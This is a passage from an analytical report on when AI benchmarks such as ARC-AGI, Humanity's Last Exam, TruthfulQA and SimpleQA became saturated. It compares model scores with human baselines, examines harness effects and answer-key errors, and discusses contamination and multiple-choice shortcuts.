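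The human baseline for ARC-AGI-1 comes from only two people, who scored 97% and 98%. No language model had a score at release, so GPT-3's 0% serves as the starting point. The gap rule requires 87.3% or 88.2%, depending on the tester, and o3's 87.5% lies between these thresholds, which are less than one puzzle apart on a 100-puzzle set. December 2024, 61 months after release, is therefore a reasonable but borderline saturation date. Typical people score lower than the two testers. In H-ARC, an independent study that Chollet and colleagues cite, online workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles, where o3 scored 82.8% even with six samples.

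The o3 that OpenAI released in 2025 was a different version and scored only 53% at its medium setting. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these puzzles, lists GPT-5.2 Pro, a publicly available model, above both thresholds, with 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle. The survey reports a 390-fold fall in cost in the year since o3. If we count only models that customers could use, the interval is 73 months.

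Training on similar puzzles probably brought these dates forward. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a sign of such training in a later model, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model's reasoning referred to the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to numbers, although the test prompt contained only the numbers. The foundation suspects that developers, deliberately or not, trained models on so many similar puzzles that the models had little left to adapt to during the test.

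### ARC-AGI-2: the date depends on whose score counts

ARC-AGI-2 came out on 24 March 2025, according to ARC Prize's list of posts. The best language models scored 3%, a level that Chollet and colleagues treat as noise. By December, ARC Prize (2025) had verified a score of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. Progress was steadier than on the first version, with a new record every month or two.

The organisers tested 407 people, who solved 66% of the grids they attempted, or 75% when each puzzle counts equally. ARC Prize also describes the set as 100% solvable by people because at least two testers solved each puzzle, but no individual scored 100%. The 66% and 75% averages include an easier training set. On the semi-private puzzles, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models, the average was only about 53%, judging by the paper's chart of how many testers solved each puzzle.

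The listing site There's An AI For That dates most of the scores needed to apply these baselines:

| Human baseline | Model that reached it | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| about 53% (rough average, semi-private puzzles) | GPT-5.2 Pro, 54.2%, 11 December 2025 | 9 months |
| 66% (share of attempted grids solved) | Claude Opus 4.6, 69.2%, 5 February 2026 | 10 months |
| 75% (average by puzzle) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 77.1%, 19 February 2026 | 11 months |
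| 100% (at least two testers solved each puzzle) | none; GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November 2026 | at least 19 months |

February 2026 is the best single date because both published averages give that month. The gap rule also gives February, since Claude Opus 4.6 passed the required 59.7% for the lower average and 67.8% for the higher one.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a game

ARC-AGI-3 measures how many actions a player needs, as well as whether the player finishes. Only moves that the player submits to the game count, so a model may reason for as long as it likes between them. For each level, h is the number of actions a median person needed, among the people who completed it, and a is the number the model needed:

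level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

A model that takes ten times as many actions as the median person earns 1% for the level. The paper's text caps a level's score at 115%, although the printed formula squares the cap too, which would allow 132%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1 to 5, so a model that fails the last level can earn at most 10/15, or 66.7%. The total score is the average over all games.

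Squaring makes progress look more sudden than it is. A model that finishes every level with twice as many actions as a human scores 25%, and halving its actions raises its score to 100%. A model may also finish some early levels and still score below 1%.

### What 100% means for people

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports tests with 486 members of the public, who each played about nine games in 90 minutes. About ten people tried each game. Participants received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved.

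The organisers describe the games as 100% solvable by people, in the same sense as the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but individual players often failed to finish them. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people solved the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. All ten people who played one game finished it, but only two of fourteen finished another. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses the same logs to estimate that the average tester would score 48%.

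A score of 100% requires finishing every level of every game about as efficiently as the median person who completed it, so it is far above what an ordinary person achieves.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the baseline was even stricter at launch, when the organisers compared models with the second-best of ten players. They switched to the median in April 2026 because one lucky early choice could decide the second-best result. ARC Prize estimated that this change and a higher cap for each level together added about half a point to scores. No model had passed 1% by then, so the effect on a strong model could be larger.

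### From 0.5% to 99.95% in five months

ARC-AGI-3 came out on 25 March 2026, although three of its games had been public since a preview in July 2025. The main scores come from the paper and ARC Prize's *Results* table:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
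| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

The table's date for GPT-6 is a day too early for measuring this interval. Franzen (2026) reported the release on 3 September in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, and ARC Prize published its analysis the same day. The gap rule requires about 90%, so the interval is 162 days, or just over five months. Nearly all of the rise came in the last eight weeks.

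ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the organisers wrongly predicted how that rise would happen. They had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, thinking that even a model that solved a game might need far more exploration than a person. But Astra, the version of GPT-6 they analysed, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

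The organisers now describe a nearly binary pattern, in which a frontier model that has worked out a game's mechanics plays it about as efficiently as people do. This helps explain the jump, because a model earns almost no credit for a game until it goes from half understanding it to understanding it, and then earns almost full credit. A score near zero may therefore be a poor guide to how close a model is to success.

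### One model, two harnesses

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% only in one of the two harnesses that ARC Prize used. The standard harness gives all models the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes that a model writes in its visible replies. The other, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran Astra in both at six levels of reasoning effort:

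| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at the lowest setting when its reasoning was preserved than at the highest setting when it wasn't. The best run also cost less with the adapter ($18,817) than in the standard harness ($26,098).

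OpenAI had raised the problem in July. Its researchers found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI reported that the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it changed both settings.

Chollet accepted the argument in part. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he considers general settings fair if every customer can use them, but not software built for this test. He conceded that different settings for different providers create a "potential parity issue", and asked that testers state the settings and the cost.

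Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, criticised the most widely quoted comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6, because the higher score comes from the adapter and the lower one from the standard harness. The objection is correct, but the title goes too far, since the model and the harness both mattered. In the standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 to 62.7% for Astra. With reasoning preserved, GPT-5.6 scored only 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private ones.

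Under the gap rule with a baseline of 100%, ARC-AGI-3 lasted five months with the adapter. In the standard harness it is still unsaturated after five months, because the score of 62.7% is well below the required 90%. If the baseline is instead the average tester's 48%, the threshold drops to about 43%, which Astra passed in both harnesses, so the saturation date is the same for both. That average comes from the public games. People would probably score lower on the harder private ones, which would lower the threshold further.

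The adapter result is more relevant for forecasting when AI could do the task at all. Customers can use the same settings, and people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The standard harness is better for comparing models on equal terms, and ARC Prize maintains that a future general intelligence should succeed using it.

Models with custom harnesses reached perfect or near-perfect scores even earlier, though only on the public games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against the game and use it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, this method scored 98.98%. On 21 August, NVIDIA (2026) reported 100% for a general coding agent built around Claude Opus 5, which had scored about 30% on its own.

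ARC Prize does not count results on public games, because system designers can study those games and replay human solutions. Its own trials support this caution, since one harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. However, NVIDIA's and Zeng's systems succeeded across all 25 games, so the models' weak results in summer 2026 were partly due to how testers connected them to the games.

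### Models outside the frontier

Most other models were still failing at ARC-AGI-3 months after GPT-6. ARC Prize's table includes these results for smaller, open and less capable models from autumn 2026:

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September | Grok 4.7 | 90.2% | 61.4% | 10.05% |
| 7 October | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.42% |
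| 17 October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| 19 October | Mercury 3 Preview | 88.5% | 61.8% | 0.17% |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |

All six models beat the 87.5% that o3 scored on ARC-AGI-1 less than two years earlier, at a cost of thousands of dollars per puzzle. Their ARC-AGI-2 scores are roughly level with those of frontier models between December 2025 and April 2026, and their scores on the games are level with those of frontier models between March and July. The table gives one score per model without naming the harness, and some of these models might do better with their reasoning preserved. Preserving it is unlikely to close the gap, since Astra scored 62.7% without preserved reasoning.

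A company that plans to use a cheap or open model should therefore not rely on the date when frontier models saturated a test set. Systems built for the task, however, can score well. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results of that year's contest, in which open-source systems ran offline on hidden tasks. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. On ARC-AGI-2, four teams passed 85%, and the best entry, by Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

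### How the organisers and critics read the result

OpenAI announced Astra as the likely start of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes ARC-AGI-3 as saturated. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and does not consider Astra to meet that definition. It regards the result as a step change in what frontier models can do, but the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and real situations are more complex and open-ended. When the organisers launched ARC-AGI-3, they had already stated that saturating it would not prove AGI.

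According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), Chollet nevertheless said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and moved his AGI forecast to an earlier date.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, called the result impressive. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he approves of the way the model builds symbolic descriptions of each game, but says it is unknown how robust that ability is. He expects many failures on open-ended real-world tasks.

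The private games differ from the public ones by design, and a model could not have memorised their solutions. That answers part of his question, but a model could still have been trained on large numbers of artificial look-alikes, which the *ARC-AGI-3* paper lists as a form of overfitting.

### Case records

The separation rule gives later dates than the gap rule for all three versions. ARC Prize's table and the earlier scores give a saturation index of about 0.79 for ARC-AGI-1 by 24 July 2026, 0.77 for ARC-AGI-2 by 2 September and 0.77 for ARC-AGI-3 by 10 November. The index has a large margin of error because the three versions have only 100 puzzles, 120 puzzles and 55 games, respectively. For ARC-AGI-3 the index is also an approximation, because that version's score is not a share of correct answers.

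| Entry | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | November 2019 | 24 March 2025 | 25 March 2026 |
| Best score at release | none published; 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 | 3.0% (o3-mini) | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Human baseline | 97% and 98% (two people) | 66% of attempted grids, 75% by puzzle (407 people) | 100% (median number of actions on every level); average tester about 48% on public games |
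| Gap rule | December 2024, 61 months, borderline (o3 preview); December 2025, 73 months (public model) | February 2026, 10 months | September 2026, 5 months (Provider Adapter); open, at least 5 months (standard harness) |
| Human-baseline rule | by June 2026, at most 79 months (Claude Fable 5, 98.5%) | February 2026, 10 to 11 months | November 2026, 8 months (GPT-6.2, Provider Adapter); open, at least 5 months (standard harness) |
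| Separation rule | by July 2026, at most 80 months | by September 2026, at most 17 months | November 2026, 7 to 8 months |
| Test conditions | prompted; leading models reason before answering | same | prompted at every turn; result depends on the harness |
| Best known score | 98.5% (several models, 2026) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2, November 2026) | 100% (GPT-6.2, Provider Adapter); 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, standard harness) |

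## Humanity's Last Exam: expert questions that frontier models had failed

Most people cannot answer the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, which came out in January 2025. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, and another requires translating a Palmyrene inscription on a Roman tombstone. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, wanted it to be the last broad academic test with fixed answers.

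### How the organisers collected the questions

The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes. According to Scale AI, each of the 50 best questions earned $5,000 and each of the next 500 earned $500, and contributors could also become co-authors of the paper. Nearly 1,000 people took part, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees.

Every question needed a short answer that a program could check and that a quick web search would not turn up. Before a contributor could submit a question, the organisers' software tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also on o1-mini and o1-preview if the question had no image. When the answer was a word, number or formula, all of these models had to fail. A multiple-choice question could still pass if only one model got it right, because that model might have guessed.

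Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 attempts. The models failed about 13,000 questions, and reviewers with graduate degrees suggested improvements to these. Organisers and expert reviewers then chose 3,000 for the first release.

Reviewers did not have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes, so mislabeled questions that had passed the model filter could stay in the set.

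After the release, the organisers paid for reports of errors and removed questions whose answers were easy to find online. They added replacements and finalised the set at 2,500 questions on 3 April 2025. About 14% of these require the model to understand an image, and 24% are multiple-choice.

### Scores at launch

All the models in the January paper scored below 10%. The table gives scores on the final 2,500 questions, including those of some models released after the filtering.

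| Model | Used as a filter | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | yes | 4.6% |
| o1 | yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | no | 8.5% |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | no | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | 21.6% |
| GPT-5 | no | 25.3% |

The filter models scored above zero because their answers vary between runs and some multiple-choice guesses succeed. DeepSeek-R1 was not used in the filtering but scored about the same as o1, a reasoning model of similar strength, so most of the difficulty was not specific to the filter models. But o3-mini, which OpenAI released a week after the exam, scored five points higher than either DeepSeek-R1 or o1.

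Phan and colleagues also asked each model how confident it was. They grouped the answers by stated confidence and calculated the calibration error

E = √( Σ (n_b / N) × (accuracy_b − confidence_b)² )

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. The error exceeded 80 percentage points for every model in the January paper. A model that is right 5% of the time and claims 90% confidence would have an error of 85 points, so the models were mostly unaware that they were failing.

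### The makers' forecast and the scores that followed

Phan and colleagues expected models to improve quickly on their exam. They noted that models had gone from near-zero to near-perfect scores on other test sets in a short time, and they thought it plausible that a model would score above 50% on theirs by the end of 2025.

The leading scores depend heavily on whether the model could use tools, usually web search and a program for running code:

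| Date | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| January and February 2025 | 13.4% (o3-mini, text only) | 26.6% (OpenAI's deep research) |
| July 2025 | 25.4% (Grok 4) | 44.4% (Grok 4 Heavy) |
| November and December 2025 | 41.0% (Gemini 3 Deep Think) | 50.0% (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
| April 2026 | 56.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) | 64.7% (Claude Mythos Preview) |

Apart from the o3-mini result, these are the developers' own figures. The Stanford AI Index 2026, an annual survey of the field, reports a gain of 30 percentage points in one year. This is consistent with the rise in scores without tools, from 8.0% for o1 to the 37.5% that Google reported for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

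The forecast was almost exactly right for models with tools, as GPT-5.2 Pro reached 50.0% in December 2025, and about four months too early for models without them. It was far more accurate than the HellaSwag paper's forecast, which extrapolated from computing power alone. Phan and colleagues had instead used a reference class, looking at how long earlier test sets lasted.

Public rankings often mix scores achieved with and without tools. LLM Stats lists Meta's Muse Spark at 58.4%, while There's An AI For That lists the same model at 42.8%. The higher score comes from a mode that runs several agents in parallel and lets them use tools. The second site also ranks Kimi K2.6, at 54.0%, above Claude Opus 4.7, at 46.9%, although only Kimi used tools.

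Scale AI's official leaderboard excludes tools, and Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* criticises that choice. Zoom has a commercial interest because it sells such agents, but customers do normally use models with search. However, the exam's questions are public, so a search can find a page that contains the answer. Scores without tools are safer for comparing models over time, although a model may still have seen the questions in training. The organisers kept a second set of questions private to check for that.

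### Why no single human baseline exists

Humanity's Last Exam covers more than 100 subjects by Epoch AI's count, and many questions require a narrow specialism within one of them. A person who can translate Palmyrene is unlikely to know about hummingbird tendons, whereas any HellaSwag question could be given to any five crowd workers.

The saturation date under the human-baseline rule therefore depends heavily on who takes the exam. One person working alone through all 2,500 questions would probably get only a few percent right, so models may have passed that level on the day of release. The experts who wrote the questions would together score 100% by definition, since their answers are the official ones.

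The most useful baseline would come from specialists answering unseen questions from their own fields. The science test GPQA has such a baseline. Specialists got 65% right, while skilled people from other fields got 34% even with web access. But GPQA covers only biology, physics and chemistry. A panel for Humanity's Last Exam would need hundreds of people, and the organisers would have to decide how narrow each person's field should be, how long they could work and whether they could consult books. Each choice could change the baseline by many points.

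Nobody has published a score from such a panel, so the human-baseline rule cannot give a date. The gap rule cannot give one either, unless the highest attainable score replaces the human score. The audits of the exam's answers allow a rough estimate of that maximum.

### FutureHouse's audit and the makers' reply

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, examined the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It had noticed errors in them while testing its agents. One of these agents compared the official answers and explanations with published research, and outside specialists then reviewed a sample of 150 questions. The specialists judged that published evidence directly contradicted 29% of the answers and supported 51%, while 19% depended on assumptions or interpretation.

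One disputed question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson. Physicists have made only a handful of atoms of this artificial element, each lasting about a millisecond, and chemists expect it would be a solid at room temperature.

The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* links the errors to the short time reviewers spent on each question. FutureHouse published a smaller set of 149 questions it considered sound.

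FutureHouse gave its error rate as 29% plus or minus 3.7 points and called this a 95% confidence interval. For a sample of 150, however, 3.7 points is only one standard error:

√(0.29 × 0.71 / 150) ≈ 0.037

A 95% interval would be about twice as wide, or roughly 22% to 36%.

Phan and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper in September 2025. They had already run two audits of 200 questions each, in which students from leading American universities worked out full solutions. Organisers, auditors and the original authors discussed every disputed answer until they agreed. After the first audit, the organisers removed or revised questions with similar faults. The second audit found a disagreement rate of 15.4%.

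In the subjects that FutureHouse had criticised, the makers' own review put the share of disputed questions at about 18%. They argued that a single reviewer is not enough, because one expert sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that settled a question when the others did not. The share rose to 25% when they counted every question to which at least one expert objected. They also defended questions based on unpublished laboratory experience, which a literature search cannot confirm.

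The first argument is convincing. Seven of the 11 percentage points between FutureHouse's 29% and the makers' 18% disappear when both sides count objections in a similar way, and sampling error could explain the rest. The defence of unpublished knowledge is weaker. An answer based on such knowledge may well be true, but if other specialists cannot confirm it, a model that disagrees has not clearly made a mistake. Even by the makers' lower figures, about one answer in six is in dispute.

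The makers also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep correcting. In February 2026 a separate team published *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for which specialists and models checked every question and answer in the exam. The team accepted 641 questions as they stood, repaired 1,170 and classed the other 689 as uncertain. Seven leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected set than on the original, and 30 to 40 points higher on items where the question or the official answer had been wrong.

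### The highest score an ideal solver could get

An ideal solver would answer every sound question correctly and lose most of the faulty ones. If e is the share of faulty questions and g is the chance of matching a faulty official answer anyway, the expected score is

ceiling = 1 − e × (1 − g)

The simplest assumption is that g is zero. It is probably a little higher, because a solver can sometimes guess what the author had in mind.

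| Basis for the estimate | Faulty questions | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Makers' second audit | 15.4% | about 85% |
| Same, with FutureHouse's rate for biology, medicine and chemistry | about 17% | about 83% |
| Implied by the gains on HLE-Verified | about 25% | about 75% |

The second estimate differs little from the first because these subjects make up only about 18% of the exam. Raising their error rate from 18% to 29% adds two percentage points to the overall error rate. FutureHouse's finding is serious for anyone who uses the exam to compare models in biology, but it hardly changes the overall ceiling unless the other subjects have error rates just as high.

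The third estimate assumes that the whole gain came from the corrected items. Gains of 7 to 10 points overall and 30 to 40 points on the faulty items then imply that roughly a quarter of the items were faulty, though the ranges allow anything from 18% to 33%. Zhai and colleagues repaired a much larger share of the questions, so many of their repairs probably didn't affect scoring.

All three estimates are consistent with a ceiling of 75% to 85%, so a model can't reach the flat 90% threshold on the original exam through expertise alone. A model that scored 90% would have reproduced many wrong answers from the answer key, which would be stronger evidence of contamination than of expertise.

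### The cleaned version of October 2026

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since produced HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. On 27 October 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted it in place of the original exam as one of nine tests in an index. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the set has 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions, and models get one attempt at each without tools.

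| Model | Reasoning | Knowledge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78% | 50% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | not stated | not stated | 60% |

These figures are not comparable with the earlier series, because HLE-Diamond has different proportions of subjects and presumably far fewer label errors. The remaining difficulty is in knowledge. GPT-6 Astra missed half of the knowledge questions, although it had almost perfect results on the ARC-AGI-3 games. A model can work out an unfamiliar rule during a test but not an obscure fact that was missing from its training data. A failure set of such facts may therefore last longer than one of puzzles, at least while the model has no access to search.

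The cleaned version also separates frontier models from the rest. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model from a developer that publishes its models for download, scored 37%.

### Whether any stopping rule has been met

The gap rule puts the saturation threshold for the original exam between 68% and 77%, using 75% to 85% in place of a human baseline and o1's 8.0% as the starting score. The best known score is 64.7%, with tools. Later models may have passed 68% without a published result, so the exam remains an open case. It lasted at least 15 months, since GPT-5.5 Pro scored only 57.2% with tools in late April 2026.

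The separation rule is not met either, because the leading scores are well below the ceiling. Claude Fable 5.1 came third on HLE-Diamond with 60%, so the fifth-best model scored at most 60%. The saturation index is therefore at most 0.64, below the required 0.7.

### Case record

| Entry | Original exam | HLE-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Release | January 2025; final 2,500 questions in April 2025 | adopted by Artificial Analysis on 27 October 2026 |
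| Best score at release | 8.0% (o1, also a filter model); 8.5% on text questions (DeepSeek-R1) | 68% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Human baseline | none; estimated ceiling of 75% to 85% as a substitute | none published |
| Gap rule (substitute baseline) | open, at least 15 months (68% to 77% needed) | no date possible |
| Human-baseline rule | no date possible | no date possible |
| Flat 90% threshold | out of reach because of label errors | open |
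| Separation rule | not met: scores well below the ceiling | not met: index at most 0.64 |
| Test conditions | prompted, with or without tools | prompted, one attempt, no tools |
| Best known score | 56.8% without tools, 64.7% with tools (Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026) | 68% (Claude Opus 5.5, October 2026) |

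## TruthfulQA and SimpleQA: questions chosen because models answered them falsely

TruthfulQA and SimpleQA, both older than Humanity's Last Exam, help test whether gaps in factual knowledge outlast failures of reasoning. TruthfulQA (September 2021) covers popular misconceptions, which are common in the text models learn from, while SimpleQA (October 2024) asks for obscure facts, which are rare in it.

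### Misconceptions learned from people

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief. One asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis, but in fact nothing in particular happens. The researchers call such an answer an imitative falsehood, a false statement that is probable given the training text. A model that predicts text better may therefore produce more of them.

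The TruthfulQA researchers tested their first questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used that experience to write another 380 without testing them on the model. GPT-3's average truth score was 28% on the untested questions and about 14% on the filtered ones. The filter made the set harder for GPT-3, but the model also did badly on the untested questions.

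An answer counts as true if it contains no false statement, so "No comment" is a true answer. Lin and colleagues therefore also recorded how many answers were both true and informative:

| Who answered | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 37.0% | 14.2% |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 19.3% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 19.3% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 20.4% | 18.2% |
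| GPT-3, 175 billion, with a prompt asking for truthful answers | 58.1% | 21.4% |
| One person with internet access | 94% | 87% |

The human baseline comes from a single participant, who answered 250 questions with a suggested limit of two minutes each.

### Why larger models did worse

The first column, where the largest GPT-3 has a lower truth score than the smallest, became the paper's best-known result because larger models usually do better on language tests. But the second column shows that the largest GPT-3 gave slightly more answers that were both true and informative. It scored lower on truth because it gave fewer vague or irrelevant answers, which had counted as true, and more definite false ones.

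Larger models also did worse when they had to choose between given answers, so evasive answers are not the whole explanation. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to remove the misconception, for example by asking about the origin of chocolate chip cookies instead of fortune cookies, larger models did better. Larger models in GPT-J's family, which was not used to filter the questions, also did worse on the original questions. Both results support the view that the models were repeating common errors rather than failing because of odd wording.

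### What human feedback changed

Lin and colleagues later added results for newer models, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI had fine-tuned by rewarding answers like the ones people preferred when comparing the model's outputs. The newer models were more truthful than GPT-3, and truthfulness began to improve with size again among the largest versions.

Scores improved slowly with model size. A straight-line extrapolation predicted that an InstructGPT model with 10²⁰ parameters, over 500 million times as many as GPT-3, would score only 48% on the multiple-choice version, compared with 95% for people. The researchers expected faster progress in practice and considered fine-tuning more promising than size alone, and they were right about both. GPT-4 scored about 60% on that version in March 2023, and the best standard result was 80.8% by November 2024.

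Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) report in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that chat models score well above base models with similar general abilities, and they attribute much of the difference to post-training. A high score requires both background knowledge and a tendency to give the true answer rather than the popular one, and human feedback can strengthen that tendency.

Recent base models also no longer become less truthful as they get larger. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports that below a certain scale, models that reason better tend to be less truthful, while above it reasoning and truthfulness improve together. All the frontier models it covers are above that scale.

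### Guessing the answer without the question

The original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA offers one right answer and several wrong ones, often paraphrases of each other. In a question about the song "Puff the Magic Dragon", one option says it is about smoking weed and another that it is about smoking marijuana. Only one option can be right, so a model can rule out both without knowing the song. Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, estimated in *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025) that simple rules of this kind could in theory score 79.6% with the question hidden.

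In response, Evans and colleagues released a version with one true and one false answer per question. Nearly all models scored higher on it, and the researchers concluded that models had not gained much from the extra options. This is weak evidence, because guessing scores 50% with two options but about 20% with five, so a model that used the shortcuts in the old version could still score higher on the new one.

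The new version also has shortcuts. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) found that 25% of the true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. Using only six features of style, including length and hedging, a simple classifier picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions. Removing 314 of the 790 answer pairs lowered its accuracy to 52.2%, close to chance.

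Fourteen open models ranked in nearly the same order on the remaining pairs as on the full set (rank correlation 0.915). Some agreement is inevitable, since the full set includes those pairs. But the result suggests that the shortcuts cast more doubt on the models' scores than on their ranking.

### When TruthfulQA saturated

The gap rule requires 90.4% true answers on the original open-answer test, or about 88% on the first multiple-choice version. No known standard result meets either threshold. But Evans and colleagues judged in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human level on the two-option version, though they had not tested people on it. By September 2025, *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) was listing TruthfulQA among the saturated tests.

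January 2025 is therefore a reasonable provisional date for saturation, giving an interval of 40 months. This date is less secure than those for HellaSwag or ARC-AGI-2 because it rests on expert judgement and an easier format. Later leaderboards don't help confirm it. Only two of the 18 models on LLM Stats' TruthfulQA ranking scored above 68.9% in September 2026, so the ranking probably omits most of the strongest models.

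### SimpleQA: short questions with one answer

Multiple-choice shortcuts are common well beyond TruthfulQA. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) recommends having models write their own answers and having another model compare them with the reference answers. SimpleQA already worked this way, with questions such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno).

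*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions. For each new question, the writer checked four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one was wrong. A second person then had to reach the same answer independently. In a final check of 1,000 questions, a third person's answers matched the official ones 94.4% of the time. The researchers traced about half of the mismatches to defective questions and estimated that around 3% of the labels were wrong.

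A grading model marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The results at launch show why the third grade matters:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 44.8 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 35.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% | 8.6 |
| o1-mini | 8.1% | 63.4% | 28.5% | 9.4 |

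The F-score is the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers among all questions, and correct answers among attempted ones. With C correct answers, A attempts and N questions, it simplifies to

F = 2C / (N + A)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered far fewer SimpleQA questions correctly than GPT-4o but had nearly the same F-score, because it declined about a third of the questions. Claude's answers played no part in choosing the questions, so its low score suggests that they were hard for frontier models in general.

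### The cleaned version and later scores

Haas and colleagues at Google found many near-duplicate questions in SimpleQA, including 119 about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. Their revised version, SimpleQA Verified, keeps 1,000 questions, with corrected answers and a better balance of topics.

Resolving conflicting sources and accepting a range for numerical answers raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 54.0 to 58.4. The researchers then removed 73 questions that the leading models all answered correctly, and the score fell to 55.6, close to the original score. At earlier steps, they had used GPT-4o and two other models to pick hard questions. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the cleaned version, while o4-mini, which was not one of those three, scored 2.9 points higher.

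These are the best known scores without web search, as shares of all questions:

| Date | Model | Test set | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | o1-preview | SimpleQA | 42.7% |
| September 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | SimpleQA Verified | 55.3% |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | SimpleQA Verified | 72.1% |
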